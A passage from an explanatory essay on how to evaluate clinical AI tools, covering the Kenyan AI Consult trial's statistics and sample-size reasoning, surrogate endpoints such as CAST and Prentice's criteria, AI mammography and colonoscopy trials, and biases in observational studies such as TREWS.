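The tool helps everywhere in this example and still has the higher overall failure rate, because 70% of its patients attended the riskier clinics, compared with 32% of the other patients. (Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.)

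Differences between clinics could explain the whole discrepancy only if the failure rate at the first eight clinics were about 2.6 times the rate at the others. That gap is large but not absurd, given that Korom and colleagues found that error rates varied notably between Penda's clinics. But the two groups in the trial were similar in age, sex and type of diagnosis, so the gap would have to come from something else, such as how ill the patients were or how easily they could come back.

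A few busy officers with many failures may also have contributed. The statistical model gives each officer a separate baseline, so these officers affect the adjusted ratio less than the raw rate. With 196 failures among 103 officers, a few such officers could make a difference.

The researchers also estimated the effect clinic by clinic. The pooled odds ratio was 0.76 (95% credible interval, the Bayesian equivalent of a confidence interval, 0.50 to 1.12), and the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The 14 of 16 count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. This adjustment is necessary because some clinics have almost no data. At Kawangware, for example, only about 0.5 failures were expected among the 24 patients without the tool.

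The adjusted ratio is still the better guide to the tool's effect because it accounts for differences between clinics that are unrelated to the tool. A simple count of failures by clinic and group would let outsiders check it. Agweyu and colleagues have promised to release patient outcomes, without names, within 12 months of publication, which would be by June 2027.

### What could blur the difference

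The definition of treatment failure includes return visits, unplanned escalation and any "safety or adverse event". This last category covers death, but also judgements that a diagnosis was missed, a referral was late or a prescription was inappropriate. Only 31 patients died or were admitted, so at least 165 of the 196 failures were less severe.

The panel can't have applied these judgements to every visit. In the earlier rollout, physicians who read the notes found an inappropriate medicine in more than half of visits, while the total failure rate in this trial was about 2%. Presumably the panel considered a prescription only when the patient had reported a problem. Someone who took an unnecessary antibiotic and felt fine would not have counted as a failure, so the outcome would miss many of the errors that the tool is meant to prevent.

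It can also miss serious errors that take longer than two weeks to cause trouble. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had sent the boy home, his cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days, and he might have counted as a success.

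Officers with and without the tool worked in the same buildings and could have learned from each other. One clinician in the earlier rollout wrote that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Agweyu and colleagues considered the risk low because officers see patients in separate rooms, but they list it as a limitation, since it would make the two groups look more alike. An error in the record system also gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool, but it affected only 45 visits.

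The trial started on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier rollout ended. Half of Penda's officers had used almost the same tool for up to 11 weeks during that rollout, and an older version, which officers ran by clicking a button, had been available since February 2024. If the researchers assigned officers without regard to the rollout, about half of the 51 officers in the comparison group had been using AI Consult the week before the trial.

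The researchers may have had a plan for this, but neither the published article nor the protocol summary, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), describes one. PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored the trial. It must have known about the overlap, because it announced the trial on 11 March, while the rollout was still under way (PATH, 2025).

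Earlier use of the tool could bias the result in either direction. In the rollout, officers with the tool triggered fewer red alerts over time. If they had learned from the tool and the learning lasted, some of the comparison group were already making fewer errors, and the trial underestimates the tool's effect on a clinician who has never used it. But officers who had come to rely on the alerts might have done worse without them after Penda switched off the tool, which would exaggerate the benefit. Penda knows who had the tool in the rollout, so the team could compare former users with the other officers in the comparison group.

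**Unheeded advice.** The trial had none of the coaching and rankings that Penda used in the main period of the rollout. The expert panel judged officers' responses to red alerts unjustified in 716 of 1,000 cases. It had rated more than 90% of the advice as safe and appropriate, so it presumably thought that officers should have followed the advice more closely. The trial therefore measures the tool's effect when clinicians are free to ignore it. A clinic that persuaded them to act on the advice might see a larger effect, or at least a different one.

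### How many patients such a trial needs

The calculation starts with the two failure rates that the researchers hope to tell apart, $p_1$ without the tool and $p_2$ with it. If each group has $n$ patients, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance typically moves it) is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A difference counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of crossing that line, the true difference must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of results fall above the point 0.84 standard errors below the true value. The true difference must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, which gives

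$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which requires about 2,300 patients in each group (7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.01²).

This assumes that patients are independent, but patients of the same officer share that officer's habits and skill. The *design effect* is the factor by which the trial must grow to compensate:

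$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\times ICC$$

Here $m$ is the number of patients per officer, and the ICC, or intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between officers. The researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which corresponds to an ICC of 0.5 ÷ 89, or 0.0056. Even that small correlation increases the required sample size by 50%. Multiplying 2,300 by 1.5 and allowing for 10% of patients to drop out gives about 3,900 per group, or 7,700 in total. The researchers set a target of 9,000, which left some margin.

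The assumed design effect seems to have been about right. The confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio is about 1.2 times as wide as an interval calculated from the raw counts alone. Squaring this ratio gives an estimated design effect of about 1.4.

The table applies the formula to three possible effects, using the same design effect each time.

| Outcome | Without tool | With tool | Patients per group if independent | Patients per group with design effect of 1.5 |
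|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, as planned | 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| Treatment failure, close to the adjusted result | 2% | 1.54% | 13,000 | 19,000 |
| Death or admission | 0.35% | 0.28% | 100,000 | 150,000 |

Halving the difference a trial is designed to detect roughly quadruples the number of patients it needs, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference. Detecting a fall of 23% therefore takes more than five times as many patients as detecting a fall of 50%. Given the width of its confidence interval, the Kenyan trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 38% or more. If the true reduction was 23%, the trial had only about a one in three chance of reaching statistical significance.

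Agweyu and colleagues planned for a failure rate of 2% without the tool, and the rate was 2.0%. They attribute the limited precision partly to an event rate "lower than anticipated", but their mistake seems to have been assuming that the tool would halve the rate. That was always ambitious, since many treatments fail for reasons that better advice would not have changed, such as an infection that doesn't respond to the right drug.

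Recruiting more patients from the same officers would not have been enough to detect the 23% reduction. The design effect grows with $m$, so each officer can never contribute more information than 1 ÷ ICC, or about 180, independent patients. However long the trial ran, the 51 officers in each group could contribute the equivalent of at most about 9,000 independent patients, and detecting the reduction takes 13,000 per group. At 90 patients each, the trial would need about 430 officers, and Penda employs little more than 100. This estimate depends on an ICC that nobody has measured precisely, but it suggests that a conclusive trial with this design would need several clinic networks. Researchers can also reduce the problem by having each clinician work for periods with the tool and periods without it.

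### How investigators and outsiders read the result

Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author and PATH's chief AI officer, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. He meant that the tool appeared safe and improved decisions, but that turning better decisions into a measurable benefit for patients was much harder. His co-author Alastair Denniston pointed out that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up on their own, so even a real improvement in reasoning may barely change outcomes.

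Mateen told NPR that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care" and that a trial would need about 139,000 people. That figure fits deaths and admissions much better than treatment failures. The article also gives a figure of more than 100,000 patients, but for rare clinical events. According to the article's acknowledgements, PATH had hired two independent academics to calculate how much larger the trial would have to be to measure serious adverse events as well. For treatment failure, the calculation above gives about 39,000 patients, plus some to allow for dropouts. Recruiting that many would take about a year at the trial's pace, while recruiting 139,000 would take more than three. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

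NPR also reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the adjusted estimate, which, unlike a raw count, depends on the statistical model. Eight more patients had treatment failures in the group with the tool than in the group without it, though readers could easily take the 23% to mean that fewer did.

The claim that the tool is safe also needs qualification. The article's abstract describes it as safe, and the expert panel found no harm that it had caused. But the discussion section states that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety. The interval for death or admission had an upper limit of 1.94, which supports the more cautious wording.

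Opinions differ on how the results would carry over to other clinics. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda had less room to improve than a weaker clinic because of its regular audits and peer review. Richard Riley, another investigator, said that researchers still need to test whether the findings apply in richer countries, where care is already good. In the earlier rollout, about half of visits had treatment errors even with the tool, so Penda had plenty of room to reduce errors. It had much less room to improve patient outcomes, since 98% of patients treated without the tool had no treatment failure.

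Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the trial, praised it for going beyond simulated cases. He was most excited about the possibility that AI could let clinicians see more patients, which the trial did not study. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital, was more worried that bad advice could lead to grave errors, and said that oversight must continue after a tool is approved.

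The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, but had no role in the trial, unlike in the earlier rollout. The result disappointed the investigators, which makes it less likely that a conflict of interest produced it.

### Fewer deaths in two hospital trials

Randomized trials can detect an effect on deaths when patients are more likely to die. Two hospital trials have done so, but both tested software that predicts risk, not a language model.

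The first trial, reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), took place in Taiwan. It tested a program that reads an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warns the physician if the patient appears to be at high risk of dying. It included 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one death avoided for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly deaths occur in the two groups, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

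The Taiwanese trial had less than twice as many patients as the Kenyan one but about 100 times as many deaths, roughly 630 compared with six. It is also easier to see how the alerts led to fewer deaths. The reduction was concentrated among patients the program had flagged as high risk (hazard ratio 0.69), who received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group.

There are reasons to think the true effect is smaller. The interval only just excludes no difference. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.6% takes about 12,000 patients per group, and the trial had about 8,000. When a trial is too small to reliably detect an effect, its statistically significant results tend to be overestimates. One secondary result looks like an overestimate. Among flagged patients, 2.4% of the control group died of heart disease, compared with 0.2% of the alert group, and it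 is hard to believe that a warning message prevents more than nine in ten cardiac deaths.

In a second, much larger trial, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) randomized 74 hospital units in two American health systems, with 60,893 hospital stays. Their software estimates a patient's risk from patterns in nurses' record-keeping, since a worried nurse tends to check on a patient and make notes more often. The risk of dying in hospital at any given time was 36% lower on units with the software (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78).

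Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25% on the same units. This makes sense if the software prompted staff to move patients before it was too late. But the trial in Kenya counted unplanned escalation to higher-level care as a treatment failure. If AI Consult led an officer to send a sick child to hospital sooner, the trial could have recorded a failure with the tool and none without it, even if the referral saved the child's life.

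## When a measured improvement stands in for patient benefit

A trial may need tens of thousands of patients to detect a small effect on their health, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner or more often. A *surrogate endpoint* is a result measured in place of the patient outcome that matters, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. When physicians rate notes to judge an AI assistant, the error rate in the notes is a surrogate for harm to patients. Doctors have relied on surrogates for decades, and some surrogates have proved badly misleading.

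### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and raised deaths

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have them often are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by comparing the drugs with a placebo. It randomized only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the extra beats, so every randomized patient had already improved on the surrogate measure.

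Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). These death rates, 8.3% and 3.5%, amount to one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. Most of the deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators stopped both drugs early. They then tested a third drug, moricizine, in patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

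The drugs had seemed likely to prevent deaths because extra heartbeats predict death and the drugs reduced them. Similarly, people often argue that an AI assistant will improve care because poor notes are associated with poor care and the tool improves the notes.

### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measure qualifies only if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

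Statisticians usually break this into four conditions, which Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the validation of surrogate endpoints in randomized experiments*, restate for a treatment $Z$, a surrogate $S$ and a true outcome $T$. Writing $f(T\mid S)$ for the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given value of the surrogate, the conditions are

$$f(S\mid Z)\neq f(S)$$
$$f(T\mid Z)\neq f(T)$$
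$$f(T\mid S)\neq f(T)$$
$$f(T\mid S,Z)=f(T\mid S)$$

For a surrogate to stand in for an outcome, the treatment must change both, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The last condition is the hardest to meet. It requires that once you know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they had tells you nothing more about how they will fare. The Encyclopedia of Cancer's *Prentice Criteria* describes this as a single pathway from treatment to outcome, running through the surrogate. The drugs in CAST failed this condition, because patients taking them had fewer extra heartbeats but died more often.

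The last condition is also hard to establish. Researchers can test for a treatment effect that the surrogate doesn't explain, but a small trial will often miss one that exists. The test also requires a trial that has already measured the true outcome, and by then the surrogate is no longer needed for that treatment. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole idea.

Later statisticians turned to collections of trials. For patient $j$ in trial $i$, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, $\alpha_i$, and on the outcome, $\beta_i$:

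$$S_{ij}=\mu_{Si}+\alpha_i Z_{ij}+\varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij}=\mu_{Ti}+\beta_i Z_{ij}+\varepsilon_{Tij}$$

They then check whether trials with a larger $\alpha_i$ also have a larger $\beta_i$. If the points lie close to a line (an $R^2$ near 1), a new trial's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on patients fairly well. A surrogate can predict outcomes among individual patients, as extra heartbeats did, without meeting this condition.

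The method needs a lot of data. With too few trials, researchers can treat each centre in one trial as a small trial, but the estimates are then very noisy. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) gives an example with 190 eye patients spread over 36 centres, some with only two patients. There is even less data for AI assistants. The randomized trial at Penda Health measured both the quality of notes and patient outcomes, but it supplies only one pair of effects, which is not enough to fit a line relating the two.

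### How a surrogate fails

Prentice and the papers he discusses describe several ways a surrogate can mislead. The table adds another that matters in screening, where the extra cases found are milder than the usual ones. Each row also gives a possible equivalent for an AI assistant.

| Problem | Example in medicine | Possible equivalent with an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment also affects the outcome by another route | CAST's drugs suppressed extra beats and raised deaths | Alerts prevent some errors but distract the clinician from the patient |
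| The treatment improves the surrogate by a route that doesn't matter to the disease | A drug lowers a risk factor without touching the process that causes illness | Alerts lead to fuller notes and the same care |
| The surrogate suits one treatment and not another | Blood pressure can stand in for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but not cholesterol drugs | Ratings of notes can compare two training courses, but not a tool that supplies text for the notes |
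| The extra cases are milder | Screening finds cancers that would never have caused symptoms | The tool corrects errors that would have hurt nobody |
| The benefit is late or incomplete | People who give up smoking still carry some of the risk from earlier years | Better treatment of high blood pressure prevents strokes years after the trial ends |

Prentice used the last problem to explain the disappointing result of the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. The intervention group improved its blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol relative to the control group, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. Each of these risk factors causes heart disease, so even a biologically sound surrogate can lead researchers to expect too much benefit for patients.

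### Breast screening: more cancers found

AI that reads mammograms has been tested in larger trials than any language model. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score and sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. It also marked suspicious areas. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or the standard one.

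Its early reports counted cancers found at screening. Among the first 80,033 women, the rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that a later analysis found 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, with 44% less reading for radiologists. Finding more cancers is only a surrogate for patient benefit, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the woman, and treating them harms her.

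The trial's main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*, was a closer measure of patient benefit. An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers against 93.

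The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI *non-inferior*, meaning not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. This is useful to a health service short of radiologists, because halving much of the reading probably doesn't let many more cancers through. But it is not evidence that AI prevents interval cancers. Confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 would take nearly 600,000 women in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for the Kenyan trial.

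Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose significantly from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of that rise could have occurred even if no woman had benefited. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so with AI it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55). If AI had prevented no interval cancers and every extra cancer it found had been harmless, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. That increase is about two-thirds of the one reported.

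AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer appeared before the next screening round. Some of the remaining 1.2 would presumably have been caught at that round anyway, and finding them earlier may help. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms. The European panel takes the more optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but a slow-growing cancer that would never have become dangerous can also fit that description. Comparing how many cancers each group has at the next round would help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis, since only earlier detection should leave fewer to find.

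The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the worrying kinds, including those larger than two centimetres (38 against 48) and those outside the slower-growing "luminal A" type (43 against 59). Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) notes that the trial was not powered to compare these characteristics, and chance could produce differences of this size.

MASAI has not shown whether AI changes deaths from breast cancer. Prentice examined a similar problem, the use of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death in mammography trials. Under his condition, the definition of "advanced" must be wide enough that women without an advanced cancer have almost no risk of dying from the disease, yet narrow enough that women with one face the same risk whether or not they were screened. The interval cancer rate does not meet the first requirement, because some women die of cancers that screening found. It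 could therefore overstate the benefit of AI, or just as easily understate it if finding those cancers earlier saves lives.

A software update can also improve an AI model's results on the cancers that are easy to count without improving them on the ones that screening misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the ones radiologists had missed, the figure was 44.5%, against 45.0% for the older version.

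### Colonoscopy: more polyps found

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI tools analyze the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

AI raises the adenoma detection rate. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 randomized trials with 38,986 patients and found increases of 15% to 26% for the three tools with the best evidence. The rate also rose in ordinary practice when the US veterans' health system gave one of the tools to 42 randomly chosen facilities. Detection increased from 50.7% to 54.9% at those facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities without the tool,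 according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The number of cancers found did not differ significantly.

The argument that AI will prevent cancer by raising detection rates comes from comparing doctors. Patients of doctors with high detection rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer. But those doctors may also be more careful in other ways, such as cleaning the bowel wall or removing each polyp completely. AI raises the rate by marking possible polyps on the screen, without making the doctor more careful, so the link with cancer may be weaker. Jason Dominitz, who led the veterans' study, thinks a reduction in cancer is likely but accepts that nobody knows.

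The size of the extra polyps also matters, because the smallest adenomas rarely become cancer. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a Taiwanese trial with 1,356 participants, found a significant gain in detection only among patients with a positive stool test, a subgroup the researchers treated as exploratory. The gain came from the smallest adenomas. Finding them still meant more frequent colonoscopies for patients, a certain burden with an uncertain benefit.

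The most direct evidence on cancer so far is weak. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes an analysis of American health records from two periods, with about 1.6 million people in each. Cancer appeared 6 to 36 months after the colonoscopy in 0.21% of patients from 2015–2019 and 0.11% of those from 2022–2025, when AI was spreading. The analysis had no data on which patients' doctors had used AI. Some patients in the later period can't yet have had 36 months of follow-up, which would lower that period's cancer rate unless the analysis allowed for it. The records also show adenomas in only 1.8% of patients in the earlier period and 3.6% in the later one, while veterans' facilities find them in about half, so the records must be missing most adenomas. Muhammad Ali Butt, who led the analysis, said the result was a temporal association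 and did not establish causation.

The AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* calls adenoma detection an "important surrogate outcome" but makes no recommendation for or against the tools, because the evidence on cancer and deaths is so uncertain. (The AGA is the American Gastroenterological Association.)

The ACCEPT trial, which randomizes people to colonoscopy with or without AI, should eventually provide better evidence. Its long-term main outcomes are bowel cancer and deaths from it, according to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*. The European Commission gives a target of 222,000 participants, but even that may be too few to show an effect on deaths. In a trial of colonoscopy itself, 0.41% of people offered screening had died of bowel cancer after 13 years, compared with 0.47% of those not offered it, a difference that could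 have been chance (HMP Global, 2026). If people in ACCEPT die of bowel cancer at the lower of these rates, the trial could reliably detect a reduction of about 18% or more, which AI would have to achieve on top of what colonoscopy already does.

### From treatment errors to treatment failures

Nobody has measured how often a treatment error at Penda's clinics harms a patient, but two published figures give a rough upper limit. In the 2025 rollout, physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. In the randomized trial that followed, treatment failed for 2% of patients without the tool. Even if every failure resulted from a treatment error, only 2 of every 57 visits with an error, or 3.5%, would have ended in failure.

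The rollout avoided a treatment error in about 7.2 of every 100 visits. If those errors were as harmful as the average one, the number of failures avoided is at most

$$0.072\times\frac{0.02}{0.57}\approx 0.0025$$

or about 2.5 per 1,000 visits. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which is 10 per 1,000 and four times as many.

Multiplying the 2% failure rate by 0.072 ÷ 0.57, the 12.7% relative reduction in errors that Korom and colleagues reported, gives the same result. So if the avoided errors are typical, failures can't fall by a larger percentage than errors do, and the tool would have had to halve errors to halve failures. The rollout's final result came too late for the trial's planners to use.

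The main assumption is that the avoided errors were as harmful as the average error, and it could be wrong in either direction. Red alerts are meant for dangerous problems, so the tool may have prevented worse errors than average. But the errors that are easiest to correct, such as a missing follow-up instruction, may be the least important. The table shows how much the answer depends on this and other assumptions.

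| Assumption | Failures avoided per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|
| Every failure comes from a treatment error, and avoided errors are average | 2.5 |
| As above, but only half of failures come from treatment errors | 1.3 |
| As above, but avoided errors are twice as harmful as average | 5 |
| As above, but errors fall by 4.3%, as in the rollout's first month | 0.9 |

Each row after the first changes only one assumption. The last row may be the most realistic for the trial because the trial, like that first month, had no coaching. The errors the tool avoided, about an eighth of the total, would have to account for half of all failures to produce the difference of 10 per 1,000 that the trial was designed to detect.

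The calculation also assumes that the physicians' ratings are accurate. Random mistakes by reviewers would make the ceiling too low, and a bias towards fuller notes would make it too high. The calculation leaves out any failures that the tool caused, and any that it prevented without correcting a treatment error, for example by prompting a clinician to explain when the patient should come back.

The trial's estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 is twice the ceiling of 2.5 in the first row, but its interval easily includes 2.5, so the two results don't conflict. A trial designed to detect a reduction of 2.5 per 1,000 would need about 46,000 patients in each group, or 69,000 after allowing for patients who share a clinician. The total of 138,000 across both groups is close to the 139,000 that Bilal Mateen gave NPR, so his figure may after all be right for a trial that measures treatment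 failures, if the effect is this small.

### The case for process measures

Given these numbers, there is a reasonable case for measuring what clinicians do. Errors are common, so a modest study can detect a change in them. By the same formula, detecting the rollout's fall in treatment errors takes about 750 visits per group, before adjusting for visits that share a clinician. That is roughly one-sixtieth of the number needed to detect the reduction in failures that might result. A hospital that required a patient-outcome study for every software update would never finish one before the next update arrived.

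Process measures are also easier to attribute to the clinician because, as Donabedian noted, many things besides care affect whether a patient recovers. The clinician chooses the medicine, and the tool is supposed to affect that choice directly. Prentice reports his colleagues' similar argument that events soon after treatment can be easier to interpret than later deaths, which other treatments and diseases also influence.

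Some harms never appear in the patient's outcome. An unnecessary antibiotic may not harm the patient but still help resistant bacteria spread to other people.

Agweyu and colleagues describe the choice of main outcome for such a general-purpose tool as an open question. Measures for a single disease miss most of what it does, and hard outcomes need too many patients. Citing Donabedian's framework, they suggest that better processes may eventually lead to better outcomes. But that link may not hold for a particular measure, and CAST showed that when the link is untested, a measure can improve while patients do worse.

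It also isn't always clear whether a higher or lower figure is better. In the Kenyan trial, officers with the tool classified 50% of patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, against 54% for officers without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had identified some patients as already having diabetes, rather than only at risk of it. The published counts give little support for this, as 32 patients with the tool and 33 without it had a diagnosis of diabetes, although those counts may leave out people diagnosed before the trial.

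Process measures are most convincing when earlier trials have shown that the process helps patients. Drugs for high blood pressure prevent strokes, for example, so if an assistant led clinicians to treat more patients with the condition, researchers could estimate the strokes prevented without waiting years to count them. The Kenyan trial measured treatment of high blood pressure, but the results showed no sign of the improvement that the ratings of treatment plans suggested.

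## Studies of deployed tools without randomization

Most hospitals that install an AI tool do so without randomizing, and researchers later look for a change in the records. Such studies are cheap and can cover far more patients than the Kenyan trial, which helps when the outcome is rare. But they are open to confounding, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without removing that bias.

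### Why simple comparisons mislead

Enthusiastic clinicians adopt new tools first and choose when to use them. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes software at Stanford that drafts a note from a recording of the visit. Each emergency physician decided, patient by patient, whether to turn it on. The comparison group therefore included both visits with physicians who never adopted the tool and visits where adopters left it off. If adopters used it only for simple cases, the results would favor the tool even if it had no effect.

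Alerts fire for the sickest patients. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied a program that alerted staff when a patient's risk score reached 65 out of 100. Patients who reached 65 had a median age of 79 and a median stay of 9.2 days, compared with 66 and 3.8 days for the others. Directly comparing the two groups' outcomes would make the alert look dangerous.

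Hospitals also tend to change several things at once. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* that two earlier studies reporting that warning systems improved outcomes came from hospitals that had also reorganized their emergency response teams, and that one of these hospitals had added many staff to its team.

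Finally, the tool can change the records that researchers use. *Policy brief*, an article on AI scribes, notes that vendors now promote them partly as a way to bill for more complex care. If a hospital starts recording more illnesses per patient, its patients look sicker on paper, and an analysis that adjusts for illness will find fewer deaths than expected even if care has not improved.

Recorded diagnoses can also fall when doctors use an AI tool. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* compared three groups of about 5,000 visits each. Doctors recorded a depression diagnosis in 9% of visits with an AI scribe, 12% of visits without any scribe in the same period and 11% of visits before the scribes arrived. They prescribed antidepressants at nearly the same rate in every group. The doctors may have missed more depression, or the AI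 drafts may have left it out of the notes, and it's impossible to tell which from the records.

### TREWS and the alerts that doctors answered late

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, was an early target for prediction software because it kills quickly and is easy to miss at first. TREWS, an alert system at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, scans patient records for signs of sepsis and prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. Scientific American reported in 2022 that about 2,000 health workers had used it in more than 760,000 patient encounters, and that the results suggested it reduced deaths.

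The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarizes the main comparison, which covered 6,877 patients with sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. TREWS was running for all of these patients, so the study compared fast responses with slow or missing ones and could not measure how many patients would have died without the software. Doctors who confirmed an alert quickly may also have recognized the sepsis without it.

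Even the comparison between fast and slow responses may be biased. If staff answer alerts more slowly and give worse care when the department is crowded, patients whose alerts are answered quickly could do better even if the alert does nothing for them.

| | Patients with quick answers | Deaths | Patients with late answers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours (10% die) | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
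| Crowded hours (16% die) | 200 | 32 | 300 | 48 |
| All | 600 | 72 (12.0%) | 400 | 58 (14.5%) |

The death rate is 2.5 percentage points (17%) lower among patients whose alerts are answered quickly, even though the alert is useless. Adjusting for each patient's age and illness wouldn't remove the difference, because crowding isn't a feature of the patient. Other biases could make the study understate the benefit of a quick response, for example if doctors confirm alerts for the most obviously ill patients first.

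*Target trial emulation* is a way to find such problems before analyzing the data. Researchers write down the randomized trial they would run if they could, including who is eligible, what each group receives, when follow-up starts and which outcome they will count. They then look in the records for patients who match each group. For TREWS, the ideal trial would compare septic patients whose doctors see the alert with septic patients whose doctors don't. Researchers who wrote this down would see that the 6,877 patients include nobody from the second group.

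Researchers could still emulate a trial comparing fast and slow responses, starting the clock for both groups when the alert fires. If a patient dies after two hours without a response, counting that patient as "slow" makes the fast group look better than it should, because everyone in the fast group lived long enough to get a response. Statisticians call this immortal time bias. The usual fix is to count each patient under both strategies until the record rules one out, and then to reweight the patients who remain. Few patients die within three hours, so this bias is probably small for TREWS.

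The key assumption, which no test can confirm, is that the records contain everything that influenced both the response and the patient's survival. Researchers can check whether the fast-response group also did better on something the response could not have affected, which would suggest hidden differences between the groups. They can also emulate a completed trial and see whether they get the same result.

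### COMPOSER and the deaths that a model expected

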